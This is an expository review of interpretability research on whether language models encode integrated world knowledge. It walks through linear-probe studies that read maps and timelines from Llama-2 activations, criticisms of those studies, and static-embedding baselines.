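# Structured world representations as evidence of integrated knowledge in language models

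## What it means for a model's knowledge to be fragmented or integrated

A large language model is a neural network that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what text comes next. Knowing facts helps with this, since a model that has learned where New Orleans is will finish sentences about New Orleans better than one that has not. Today's models have clearly learned many facts, but how those facts fit together inside the model is much less clear, and two findings from 2023 suggest opposite answers.

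Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Tom Cruise when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This looks like fragmented knowledge, a collection of unconnected associations in which one leads from son to mother and none leads back. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of almost 40,000 places and drew a rough map of the world from the numbers the models computed while processing them. The map looks like integrated knowledge, because thousands of facts from separate sentences are arranged in roughly the right order.

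### From text to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" as an example. The lists for its four tokens pass through a long series of computing steps called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "Orleans" takes in information from the list for "New". Information never moves from later tokens to earlier ones. A small neural network then reworks each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model uses only the list for the final token, "in", to give every possible next token a probability, which should be high for "Louisiana" and low for "aardvark".

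*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a language model's processing as a running total, in which each layer reads the current list of numbers for a token, computes something and adds the result back in. An activation is that list at one layer for one token. In the smallest Llama-2 model, the list is 4,096 numbers long and there are 32 layers, which makes about 131,000 numbers for every token of text. An activation can be thought of as a point. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and 4,096 numbers fix a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where points still have distances and directions between them.

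Most place names are longer than one token. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reran part of Gurnee and Tegmark's work and found that, in one of its two models, 97% of the names were split into several tokens, typically three. No single token represents the place, so attention has to combine the pieces, and researchers therefore usually take the activation at the name's last token. No question about the place has appeared by then, but Gurnee and Tegmark expected to find location there because a model that must be ready for whatever text comes next benefits from retrieving facts about a place as soon as its name is complete.

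Researchers can't interpret the raw numbers by looking at them, so they use a linear probe. They collect the activations for several thousand places whose latitudes they already know, then find a single set of weights, one for each of the 4,096 numbers, whose weighted sum gives roughly the right latitude for each place. They then apply the same weights to places that weren't used in the fitting. If the latitudes are still about right, the activations contain latitude in a form that can be calculated with a weighted sum.

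A probe is separate from the model and receives only the activation, not the text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the procedure to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. The probe is limited to weighted sums because an elaborate enough probe could compute the answer itself, and its success would then reveal little about the model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) build this worry into their definitions in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, and add that even weighted sums are fairly powerful when there are thousands of numbers to weight.

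Probes fitted to tell true sentences from false ones can also mislead by detecting something that only coincides with truth on the original sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein found this when they tested another team's probes. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the data included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

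### Streets and towns

A woman who moved to a town a month ago and takes the same few walks can answer questions about Mill Street, where the bakery is, and about Station Road. But she can't say how to get from the bakery to the station, because she hasn't learned that the two streets meet behind the church. Her neighbour, who has lived there for thirty years, can describe a walk he has never taken. When he hears that the council has closed a bridge, he can revise a dozen routes at once, while she finds out about each affected route separately.

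Her knowledge of the town is fragmented because she knows the facts separately, and knowing one does not lead her to use the related ones. His is integrated because he uses the facts together when he answers different questions, does different tasks or learns something new. Most people's knowledge of most subjects is somewhere in between, and there is no reason to expect a language model's knowledge to be completely fragmented or completely integrated.

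A model's knowledge can be fragmented in how it is stored or in how it is accessed. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) studies storage. It defines compartmentalization as learning the same content separately for each form in which it appears, such as English and Swahili, and in the worst case keeping parallel copies. To induce this, Howe and Wingate encoded text in up to eight separate token vocabularies, so that the material was statistically identical in each but shared no tokens. Models trained with more vocabularies needed more training to reach the same quality of prediction, which suggests that they were relearning material instead of sharing it across vocabularies. The models were small, with at most a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and Howe and Wingate acknowledge that the effect might disappear at larger scale.

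*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) is about whether models can access the facts they have stored. A model may be able to finish a Wikipedia passage about the club where the band Oasis played its first gig, which shows that it has stored the fact, and still fail when asked which band first played at that club.

The hypothesis being tested is the purest version of the fragmented view, in which a model's facts are isolated associations, each a learned tendency to follow certain words with certain others. Gurnee and Tegmark describe this as "a massive collection of correlations" and contrast it with the idea that a model, while compressing its training text, learns something more compact and coherent about the world that produced the text.

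Correct answers alone cannot show whether a model's knowledge is fragmented or integrated. Li and colleagues point out that a program could track a game of tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up every sequence of moves in a table, and it would be odd to say that the table contains a model of the game. A large enough set of separate associations would likewise pass any list of questions written in advance. Researchers therefore examine the model's internal activations. If a model's facts are isolated, its activations for Lyon and Marseille need not be related in any particular way, and it could link each city to France by a different mechanism. When one set of weights can be used to read the latitude of both cities, and of thousands of other places, from their activations, the separately learned facts are on a common scale.

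A weakness in this argument is that word associations carry some geographic information by themselves, because neighbouring towns appear near similar words. Barenholtz recovered part of the map from static word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector and have no layers. Internal structure is therefore evidence against the hypothesis only to the extent that it goes beyond what these associations provide.

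### Four tests

"Structure" can mean several things, and much confusion comes from finding one kind of structure and claiming another. The following four tests distinguish them. Here, an entity is a particular person, place, work or organisation that facts are about.

- *Shared format.* The model encodes the same kind of fact in the same way for different entities. For example, a probe that a researcher fitted to the latitudes of cities also gives the right latitudes for lakes and cathedrals.
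- *Global layout.* The encoding fixes how entities relate to one another generally, including pairs that no text ever mentions together. For example, the activations for Lima and Ulaanbaatar place the two cities the right distance and direction apart, although no sentence in the training text compares them.
- *Use.* The model's answers depend on the encoding, so that changing it changes them accordingly. For example, when a researcher shifts the activation for Oslo southwards until it reads like a point in Sicily, the model answers that Oslo is south of Rome.
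- *Transfer.* A fact that the model learned through one task, wording or language becomes available through others. For example, a model that learns from an English ferry timetable that some new town lies on the Black Sea can answer, in Turkish, whether the town is east of Vienna.

A direct change like the one in the Oslo example is an intervention. The researcher alters an activation while the model runs and observes what happens to the output.

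These four tests are a working standard, since the field has no established one, and other proposals use different criteria. Li and colleagues require a network's "world model" to be learned, emergent and causal. Learned means that a comparably simple function could not already read the structure from the input. Emergent means that such a function could not read it from the output either, as it could if the task itself demanded the structure. Causal means that the structure affects what the network produces. For belief, Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subject matters, and use. Uniformity resembles shared format, and both lists include something like the use test. Transfer has the weakest counterpart, though coherence is similar in requiring that a change of wording not change the belief. Philosophers' accounts of representation and understanding add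 further requirements. Herrmann and Levinstein treat their requirements as matters of degree, and the four tests here should be read the same way, since a model can pass global layout for continents and fail it for the streets of one city.

### Why passing one test does not settle the next

A model can represent every place in the same format without representing how places are arranged. Suppose its only information about a place's location is a country label, encoded the same way each time. Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe could still produce a respectable world map, because it is fitted to the true coordinates and can learn to turn the label for Peru into the coordinates of the middle of Peru. Every place would land at the centre of its country, and the geography would be in the probe, not the model. They tried to rule this out by leaving whole countries out of the fitting, with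 mixed results. The worry persists because getting places into the right country does not guarantee a finer layout. Barenholtz's reanalysis found that the ordering of places *within* a country was poor in every representation he tested, static or not.

A model can also contain a structured layout that it never uses. Li and colleagues illustrate this with an activation split into two parts, where one part holds a perfect map and every later layer reads only the other. A probe would find the map, but deleting it would not affect the model's output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* accordingly classes probing as correlational, and Gurnee and Tegmark caution that a successful probe does not imply that the model uses what the probe reads. Interventions can show whether the model uses it. Li and colleagues describe a 2017 network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon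 reviews, in which one unit tracked whether a review was favourable. When the researchers fixed that unit at one value, the network wrote positive text, and when they fixed it at another, it wrote negative text.

Language models also show the gap between layout and use. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated common words to the squares of a small grid and gave models a long sequence of these words, produced by a random walk between neighbouring squares. The models received only the words, but after enough of them, the activations for the words were arranged like the grid, which is a global layout of a tiny world that existed only in the prompt.

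The four openly available models tested could then continue the walk with a valid next word. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens between it and the answer, although their activations mirrored the grid just as well. They also did badly when they had to infer a rule from examples, such as "go two squares down", and apply it to a new word. On the four-by-four grid they scored roughly 40%, which was among the better results. They did much better when given the grid's coordinates in plain text, with some scoring above 75%, so difficulty with the rule cannot fully explain the poor results.

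Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert in a context if it plays no causal part in the response, deployable if it does, and flexibly deployable if it also works in contexts other than the one that produced it. The last two are close to use and transfer. Their grids don't directly test what a model knows about Lyon, which it has seen in training many thousands of times, but they do show that a good layout does not guarantee use or transfer. A model can also start using a layout that was inert. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that performance improves when the prompt includes worked examples from other worlds of the same shape, with the words in different places.

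A model that uses a representation in one setting may not use it in others. For example, it might use its encoding of latitude whenever a question asks which of two cities is further north, but never when the question is about the length of a winter day. Li and colleagues call structure that works only for some inputs a local world model, and they suspect that this is the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

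Calderon and colleagues measure a related gap using only the models' behaviour. They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in its original Wikipedia context, and as known only if the model answers four questions about it, with two phrasings in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but when they had to answer without reasoning, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Rewording a question made no detectable difference, but reversing it or asking about something obscure did.

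Conversely, a model that does poorly on shared format or global layout may still relate its facts to one another in some other way. Lepori and colleagues make this point about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and may hold a structure in those steps without any matching geometry in their activations. The strongest ones they tried had some success with the grid rules, though not reliably. In Calderon and colleagues' data, reasoning before the answer recovered 40–65% of the facts that such models had encoded but could not recall directly. Failing to find a map in a model's activations therefore doesn't rule out a map elsewhere.

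## Reading places and dates off a model's activations

Gurnee and Tegmark tried to extract a literal map of the world and a timeline of history from a language model. Their study came out in 2023 and appeared the next year at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Much later work on structure inside language models either borrows their method or disputes what it shows. They worked mainly with Meta's Llama-2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and also with Pythia, a family of smaller open models. All of these are now several generations old, so the scores below describe only those models.

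### Six lists of names

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled three lists of places and three lists of things with dates. The world list contains populated places, natural features and structures from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. They dropped any place whose article had fewer than 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020, because a model is unlikely to have learned much about places that few people read about. The United States list adds colleges, counties, cities and zip codes. The New York list comes from the city government's register of schools, churches, bridges, public housing and similar sites.

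The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000 and are limited to the 350 most famous from each decade. The songs, films and books date from 1950 to 2020. Many titles are generic, so Gurnee and Tegmark put the creator's name in front, as in "Stephen King's It". The headlines date from 2010 to 2020 and come from the *New York Times* desks that cover current events.

About a quarter of the place names in the world dataset originally ended with a state or province, like "Dallas County, Iowa". A probe on the last token would then read the activation at "Iowa", so Gurnee and Tegmark rearranged such names into the form "Iowa's Dallas County". This keeps the state in the name but moves it away from the token the probe reads.

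### Fitting the probe

They ran each name through the model, usually with nothing else in the prompt, and saved the activation at the name's last token after every layer. In the 70B model an activation has 8,192 numbers, so each layer and list of names gives a table with one row per name and 8,192 columns.

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted the probes to most of the names and tested them on the rest. They kept closely related names on the same side of the split, so all the works of one author, for example, went either into the fitting or into the test. Otherwise a probe could have dated one Stephen King novel by recognising another. Barenholtz's rerun used the same split and tested on 6,690 of its 33,500 world places, which implies that the test set was about a fifth of the whole.

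The probe is a standard statistical method called ridge regression:

Ŵ = argmin over W of ( ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² ) = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

- *A* is the table of activations, with one row per name.
- *Y* is the table of right answers. It has two columns for places (latitude and longitude) and one for dates.
- *W* is the table of weights, with one column for each quantity the probe predicts. Multiplying *A* by *W* gives the probe's predictions.
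- ‖Y − AW‖² is the sum of the squared errors over all the names.
- λ‖W‖² is a penalty on large weights. The number λ sets how heavy the penalty is.
- *Ŵ* is the particular *W* that makes the total as small as possible.

The right-hand side is the exact solution, where *I* is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and ⁻¹ is the matrix inverse.

The penalty discourages the probe from using its thousands of weights to fit chance patterns in the training names. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, using only the training names. This method scores each candidate value by how well a probe fitted to all but one of the names predicts the place or date of the one left out.

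### Scores

The table shows R² on the test names for activations taken 60% of the way through each model. The nonlinear probe is a small neural network with 256 units, so it can combine the numbers in an activation in more complicated ways than a weighted sum.

| Dataset | Names | 7B, linear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
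| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

An R² of 0.911 leaves about 9% of the variance unexplained. Because variance is a squared quantity, the typical error is about 30% of the typical spread, which is a long way on a world map. When Barenholtz reran the 7B probes, he got nearly the same scores as the originals, 0.87 for places and 0.78 for year of death. Half of the predicted places were more than about 760 km from the true location, which is further than Paris is from Marseille, and the median error for year of death was 95 years.

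The nonlinear probe barely improves on the weighted sum. On the 70B model its largest gain is 0.015, for world places, and it does slightly worse on three of the six lists. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the models encode place and time linearly, or at least that a weighted sum is enough to decode them.

The scores rose steadily through the first half of the layers and levelled off. Larger models did better, and the Llama-2 models did much better than Pythia. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute this gap to training data, since Llama-2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. Asking the model for the coordinates ("What is the latitude and longitude of...") made little difference, which fits their expectation that a model retrieves such facts as soon as it reaches the end of a name. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores by a surprising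 amount, and writing the names in capitals lowered them less.

Results were weakest for New York, which Gurnee and Tegmark expected because most of the sites are obscure. But the largest model's advantage over the others was also greatest there, and they suggested that still larger models might form detailed maps of individual cities.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gives a reason to doubt that the New York scores show a map. He predicted locations without a language model, using only counts of every sequence of two to four characters in the names. Spelling is surprisingly useful for this, since a name that ends in "ów", for example, is probably Polish. The spelling predictors reached an R² of 0.61 for world places, 0.46 for US places and 0.33 for New York. The Llama-2 probes score well above this for the world and the United States, where they cover 63–77% of the distance between the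 spelling score and a perfect one. For New York, the 7B model's 0.22 is below the spelling score, and the 70B model's 0.36 is within the spelling score's margin of error (0.29–0.37). The names of New York sites often include a borough or a number, and a probe could get its whole score from those.

A more recent paper, *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026), reports a similar result for Los Angeles. It examined models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen and Gemma families as they processed descriptions of locations in the city. Without extra training on the task, the models' activations showed little coherent spatial organisation, and clusters of similar activations were scattered almost at random over the map. Training the models on locations improved this, so they can represent a coherent layout, but they don't seem to learn much of one from ordinary text.

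### A map made of country labels

The world score is harder to attribute to spelling, but the worry about country labels still applies. Gurnee and Tegmark expected the models to have a separate feature for membership of each country.

Suppose that the activation for every French place contains the same pattern of numbers, u_France, and nothing else about location, and that Polish and Peruvian places likewise contain u_Poland and u_Peru. Suppose also that each pattern has length 1 and that the patterns are orthogonal, meaning that a weighted sum can respond to one of them and ignore the others. The probe for latitude can then use these weights:

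w = 46.5 × u_France + 52 × u_Poland − 9 × u_Peru + …

The numbers are the latitudes of the middle of each country. Lille, at 50.6°N, and Marseille, at 43.3°N, are about 830 km apart. When the probe multiplies either city's activation by *w*, only the French term contributes, so it predicts 46.5°N for both. A longitude probe built the same way predicts 2.5°E for both. Together the probes place both cities at the same point in the middle of France, more than 400 km from either one.

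A world map made using only each place's country would still look good, because most of the variation in places' locations is between countries. In Barenholtz's calculation, a predictor given only the country reaches an R² of 0.96, higher than any of the Llama-2 probes.

### Leaving out countries, centuries and kinds of thing

One way to tell whether the model has a map or only labels is to fit the probe without any French places and then test it on them. If the model has only orthogonal country labels, nothing in the probe's training data would lead it to put weight on u_France, so it should place French cities no better than chance.

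Gurnee and Tegmark did this for each country, and for each US state, New York borough, century, decade and year in the other lists. They scored the results by proximity error, which for Oslo is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the real Oslo than Oslo's own predicted position is. A perfect prediction scores 0 and random guessing scores 0.5. They used this measure because a 500 km error matters much more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia.

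Gurnee and Tegmark ran a similar test on types of entity. A latitude probe might be the sum of two probes, one for cities and another, in an unrelated direction, for lakes. If so, a probe fitted without lakes should fail on lakes. The table gives the 70B model's proximity errors for both tests, alongside those for the ordinary test split. The two "ordinary split" columns differ partly because Gurnee and Tegmark never held out the most common type in a list, such as songs.

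| Dataset | Ordinary split | Country, century etc. left out | Ordinary split | Entity type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

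The error for world places more than doubles when the probe is trained without any places from the country being tested, but it stays far below 0.5. This rules out a model that has only unrelated country labels. When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions, the held-out countries mostly lay in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. They read this as weak evidence that the model has its own spatial coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

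They called the evidence weak because a model's labels for places can cover several countries. A model might have features for "in Western Europe" or "where people speak a Romance language". A probe that had learned from Spain, Italy and Belgium where such places tend to be would then put France roughly where it is, even if the model had no map. Barenholtz ran a stricter test that left out whole continents. For every representation he tested, including the Llama-2-7B activations, the probe's predictions were worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. Labels for world regions would produce this result, but it isn't decisive. If the probe has to learn from examples how to convert activations into positions, it could also fail on a model with a real map when a fifth of the world is missing from those examples.

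Date probes generalize much better than place probes. Leaving out a century raises the error for historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119. But when the fifteenth century is left out, for example, the probe still trains on the fourteenth and sixteenth, so it only has to interpolate. When Barenholtz left out a fifth of the figures at a time, in blocks by year of death, the Llama-2-7B probe's R² fell from 0.78 to 0.19.

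The probes mostly carry over to kinds of entity they weren't trained on. Training on cities is nearly as useful for placing lakes and buildings as training on other lakes and buildings, and for historical figures, leaving a type out of training makes no difference. This is good evidence for a shared format. The clear exception is entertainment, where the error rises from 0.159 to 0.271. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the probe still put the works in roughly the right order. It seems to have dated them too early or too late overall, because books, films and songs are spread differently over the decades. The error on headlines also rises noticeably, which they don't discuss.

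### Labels, patches or coordinates

A probe has thousands of weights for each quantity and could use them to memorise the answers, so Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted probes to only a few principal components of the activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. With a few components, a probe put places and dates in roughly the right order, but R², which depends on the actual values, rose much more slowly as components were added. They concluded that place and time are prominent in the activations and that the extra weights mostly go into converting the model's units. This is evidence against an explanation based on two hundred unrelated country labels, which would be spread over far more than a dozen components, but not against one based on a handful of labels for large regions.

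Later work on the same data found features that resemble labels. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) extracted the main directions that encode US location in Llama-2-7B and rotated them to make each one as sparse as possible. Many of the resulting features respond to a single state, and the features for time separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. Because the rotation favours compact patches, it might divide even a smooth map into states. The result still shows that a description in terms of patches fits the activations well.

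Patches and coordinates may be compatible. Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured that the models use a "hierarchical mesh", in which a place is a blend of the nearest reference points at several scales. If a model has one feature for "near Paris" and another for "near Lyon", and a town activates each at half strength, the weighted sum that put Lille and Marseille on the same spot puts this town at 47.3°N, halfway between the two cities. A set of patches is therefore a map if places belong to each patch to a degree that follows distance, but not if every French town is just marked as French. Probing scores alone don't distinguish these cases very well, and the evidence within countries is poor.

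### Neurons that respond to place and time

Gurnee and Tegmark built the probes themselves, so they also looked for parts of the model that do the same job. The small network in each layer has thousands of units called neurons, whose weights determine what they read from the activation and what they write back. They searched for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's, and found several that track latitude, longitude or date fairly well on their own, across all the types of entity in a list. These neurons formed while the model was being trained only to predict the next token.

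The activation of one neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model prompts saying that a particular work by a particular creator "was written in 19", so that the next token had to supply the decade. They then fixed the neuron's activation at different values and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. In all three examples they show (a song, a film and a book), changing this one activation could change the model's answer.

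They also set individual neurons to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten points in the text where its predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, all ten were about climate or temperature, such as a town's code in the Köppen climate classification. For another, zeroing the neuron most impaired the model's prediction of the word "Europe", as in a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes there.

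The climate result suggests that a neuron aligned with geographic coordinates also helps with a different question about the same place. But the evidence that the model uses its place and date features is still thin. The lists contain only the ten worst cases for each neuron, the dating experiment covers one sentence pattern and three works, and no experiment has shifted a place's represented location and shown that the answer shifts with it. Gurnee and Tegmark called the neurons very strong evidence that the model uses these features, but said they had only conjectured, not shown, that the features support a fuller world model.

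### Newer models

There appears to be no published rerun of the six lists on a model from 2025 or 2026. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it studies commercial embedding models. These turn a whole piece of text into one list of numbers, mostly for search, and companies sell access to them without revealing their internals. The geographic results come from Google's text-embedding-004, which is much older than the study.

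The method needs far less information than a probe does. It takes a few pairs of seed examples at opposite ends of a scale, such as a very northerly and a very southerly place, subtracts one embedding from the other in each pair, and adds up the differences. The sum gives a direction, and every other place is scored by how closely its embedding aligns with that direction. With only two pairs of seeds and Google's model, the scores correlated at 0.796 with true latitude and 0.941 with true longitude.

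This matters for the country-label problem because four seed places can't supply the locations of two hundred countries, so the order of the other places must come from the embeddings. That order could reflect only a loose resemblance, with African places more like one seed and Scandinavian places more like another, but even that is more structure than a set of unrelated labels would have.

For time, Feuerstein and colleagues used State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019 and five years of daily news. The embeddings ordered the texts well between the seed dates but failed when the researchers applied a direction drawn from one period to earlier or later dates. They concluded that the direction reflects how the news changes over a particular stretch of years and isn't a general axis of time. Barenholtz's probes had much the same difficulty with the blocks of missing death years.

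### Cities in the Atlantic

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, responded to the study soon after it came out. He didn't doubt the results, but he pointed out that the published world map puts dozens of American cities in the Atlantic Ocean, thousands of miles from the coast. He argued that no competent person would put them there, and that text that correlates with geography can't take the place of a map.

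A linear probe can place a city in the ocean partly because it outputs a single weighted sum, which can't represent uncertainty between two locations. Without context, "Birmingham" could be the city in England (52.5°N, 1.9°W) or the one in Alabama (33.5°N, 86.8°W). If the activation represents both equally, the probe averages their coordinates and predicts 43°N, 44°W, in the middle of the Atlantic. A person with the same uncertainty would say "England or Alabama", and the model might too if asked. Nothing in the probe restricts its predictions to land. Feuerstein and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their own data, where the Statue of Liberty is badly misplaced, perhaps because it has replicas all over the world.

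*Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) suggests that a probe's errors can be much larger than the model's own. Berdnikov and Liokumovich read the positions of stars and constellations off the activations of seven open models, including Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b. At best, the typical error was between 12° and 21°. But when asked directly for coordinates, the models that reason before answering placed most of the stars, galaxies and clusters to within 1°.

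So a misplaced point on a probe's map is poor evidence that the model is wrong about where something is. The same result also makes it harder to argue that the map matters. If the models can give much better coordinates than their activations seem to contain, they may not be getting them from the map, and Berdnikov and Liokumovich say they don't know what the map is for. In 2023, Marcus's colleague Ernest Davis made a related bet that a model asked for distances would not calculate them from the positions on the map.

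### Where east meets west

Davis also objected that the map's longitude runs in a straight line from −180° to 180°, so its two ends never meet. Suva in Fiji (178°E) and Apia in Samoa (172°W) are about 1,150 km apart, but they are near opposite ends of this scale.

The line comes, at least in the first instance, from how the researchers set up the probe. They had it predict longitude as a single number and scored it by squared error, so they would have got a line whatever shape the model's own representation had. *More than Correlation* (2023) made this criticism soon after the study appeared and proposed fitting probes by the real distance between the predicted and true points on a sphere, which treats 180° east and 180° west as the same place. A fairer test would compare a probe fitted to latitude and longitude with one fitted to the three coordinates of a globe, which should do better if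 the model's representation is round. The existing results slightly favour a flat representation, since a nonlinear probe could unroll a globe and the one that Gurnee and Tegmark tried gained only 0.015. However, few places in the data are near 180° longitude, where a flat map breaks, so a round representation might not have shown up.

Feuerstein and colleagues tested this on well-known cities, dividing the world into three stretches: Manhattan east to Budapest, Budapest to Tokyo, and Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. If the model used a flat map, it should get the order wrong on the last stretch, because Los Angeles would be beyond Manhattan instead of on the way to it. But that stretch had the highest correlation of the three between the scores and the true order, at 0.931. They say only that the model may be capturing a circle. Each stretch had its own seeds and its own direction,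 so the result shows that cities grow less similar to the seeds as they get further away. A closed loop would produce this pattern, but so would a looser arrangement in which each region resembles its neighbours.

The sky provides a cleaner case, because Berdnikov and Liokumovich compared a flat chart with a sphere. Astronomers locate objects by declination, which works like latitude, and right ascension, which works like longitude and jumps from 360° back to 0°. A model with a flat chart would put neighbouring stars on either side of the jump far apart. Berdnikov and Liokumovich measured the distances between the objects' activations and calculated how much of those distances each coordinate could explain. The coordinates of a sphere explained a good deal, but right ascension treated as a straight line explained nothing, so they concluded that there was no flat chart.

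Language models can therefore hold a layout that closes on itself. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, also found the twelve months arranged in a loop and the years of history along an open curve, and they attribute the difference to which words occur together in text. These results don't settle whether models hold a closed layout of the Earth. The sky result also depends on the prompt. The sphere appeared with prompts about what is close to a star, such as "in star atlases X lies close to", and was most visible in the eight strongest components of the activations. With more general prompts about the same stars, it almost vanished from those eight components and was weak even in the strongest 32. In gpt-oss-120b it was barely there with either kind of prompt, although that model located more than 70%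 of the objects to within 1° when asked for their coordinates.

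## How much of the map comes from word associations

Researchers drew rough maps from text fourteen years before Gurnee and Tegmark's study, using little more than a record of which words appear near each other. Later work measured how much of the Llama-2 map can be reproduced from such a record.

### Maps drawn from newspapers and a novel

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, studied fifty of the largest cities in the United States using samples of mid-1990s articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*. They expected that "cities that are located together are debated together". But neighbouring cities may never share a paragraph in a modest sample, so they used latent semantic analysis, which compares the contexts in which words occur. The method counts how often each word appears in each paragraph, then compresses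 this table so that 300 numbers describe each word. Louwerse and Zwaan used these numbers to calculate how similar each pair of cities was. A standard algorithm then arranged the cities in two dimensions so that similar ones lay close together.

The algorithm received no coordinates, so it couldn't have learned geography from the right answers, as a probe can. The arrangement matched the real map with a correlation of 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. These maps are rough, but better than chance. Gatti et al. (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, point out that this kind of analysis recovers only relative positions, and can't distinguish a map from the same map with north and south swapped.

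Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of its fictional world, Middle-earth.

In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) fitted probes to predict the locations of 3,527 cities, each with at least 100,000 people, from representations of their names. The representations came from three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and from Word2Vec, a set of static word embeddings. The average error was between 2,500 and 5,000 km. Word2Vec did about as well as BERT and RoBERTa and better than GPT-2. To show how text could carry location, they gave the example of the bridge between Copenhagen and Malmö, which texts often call by the names of both cities. They conjectured that thousands of such links might add up to a fairly detailed map.

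Gurnee and Tegmark attributed the poor results of this work to the small size of the models, the largest of which had 345 million parameters. But they did not try static embeddings on their own much longer lists.

### The same places without a language model

Barenholtz ran Gurnee and Tegmark's ridge regression on static embeddings instead of the model's activations. He kept their world places and historical figures, and their division of the names into fitting and test sets. He took the embeddings from three published collections: Word2Vec, fastText, and a GloVe set trained on 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news. Each vector is 300 numbers long, and a name's vector is the average of its words' vectors, so the vector for "St. Peter's Basilica" is the average of those for "St", "Peter's" and "Basilica".

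On places, fastText reached an R² of 0.59, Word2Vec 0.56 and GloVe 0.50. On year of death, they scored 0.57, 0.42 and 0.50 respectively. Llama-2-7B's published scores are 0.88 on places and 0.79 on year of death, so averaged word vectors reach more than half of its R² on both tasks with no further processing of the name.

Averaging severely weakens the first baseline, though. The average for St. Peter's Basilica reflects that it is a church but contains little about Rome, and both Birminghams get the same vector. Barenholtz therefore added a second baseline, Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own vector. Training adjusts an article's vector to predict both the words around links to that article and the other articles it is linked with. The vectors are still static, but each represents one place or person. The table scores every representation only on the items that have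 such a vector, which are 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures. The column on order within countries gives a correlation for latitude, which a later paragraph explains.

| Representation | Places, R² (latitude / longitude) | Places, median error | Order within countries | Year of death, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.12 | 0.62 |
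| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 | 0.82 |

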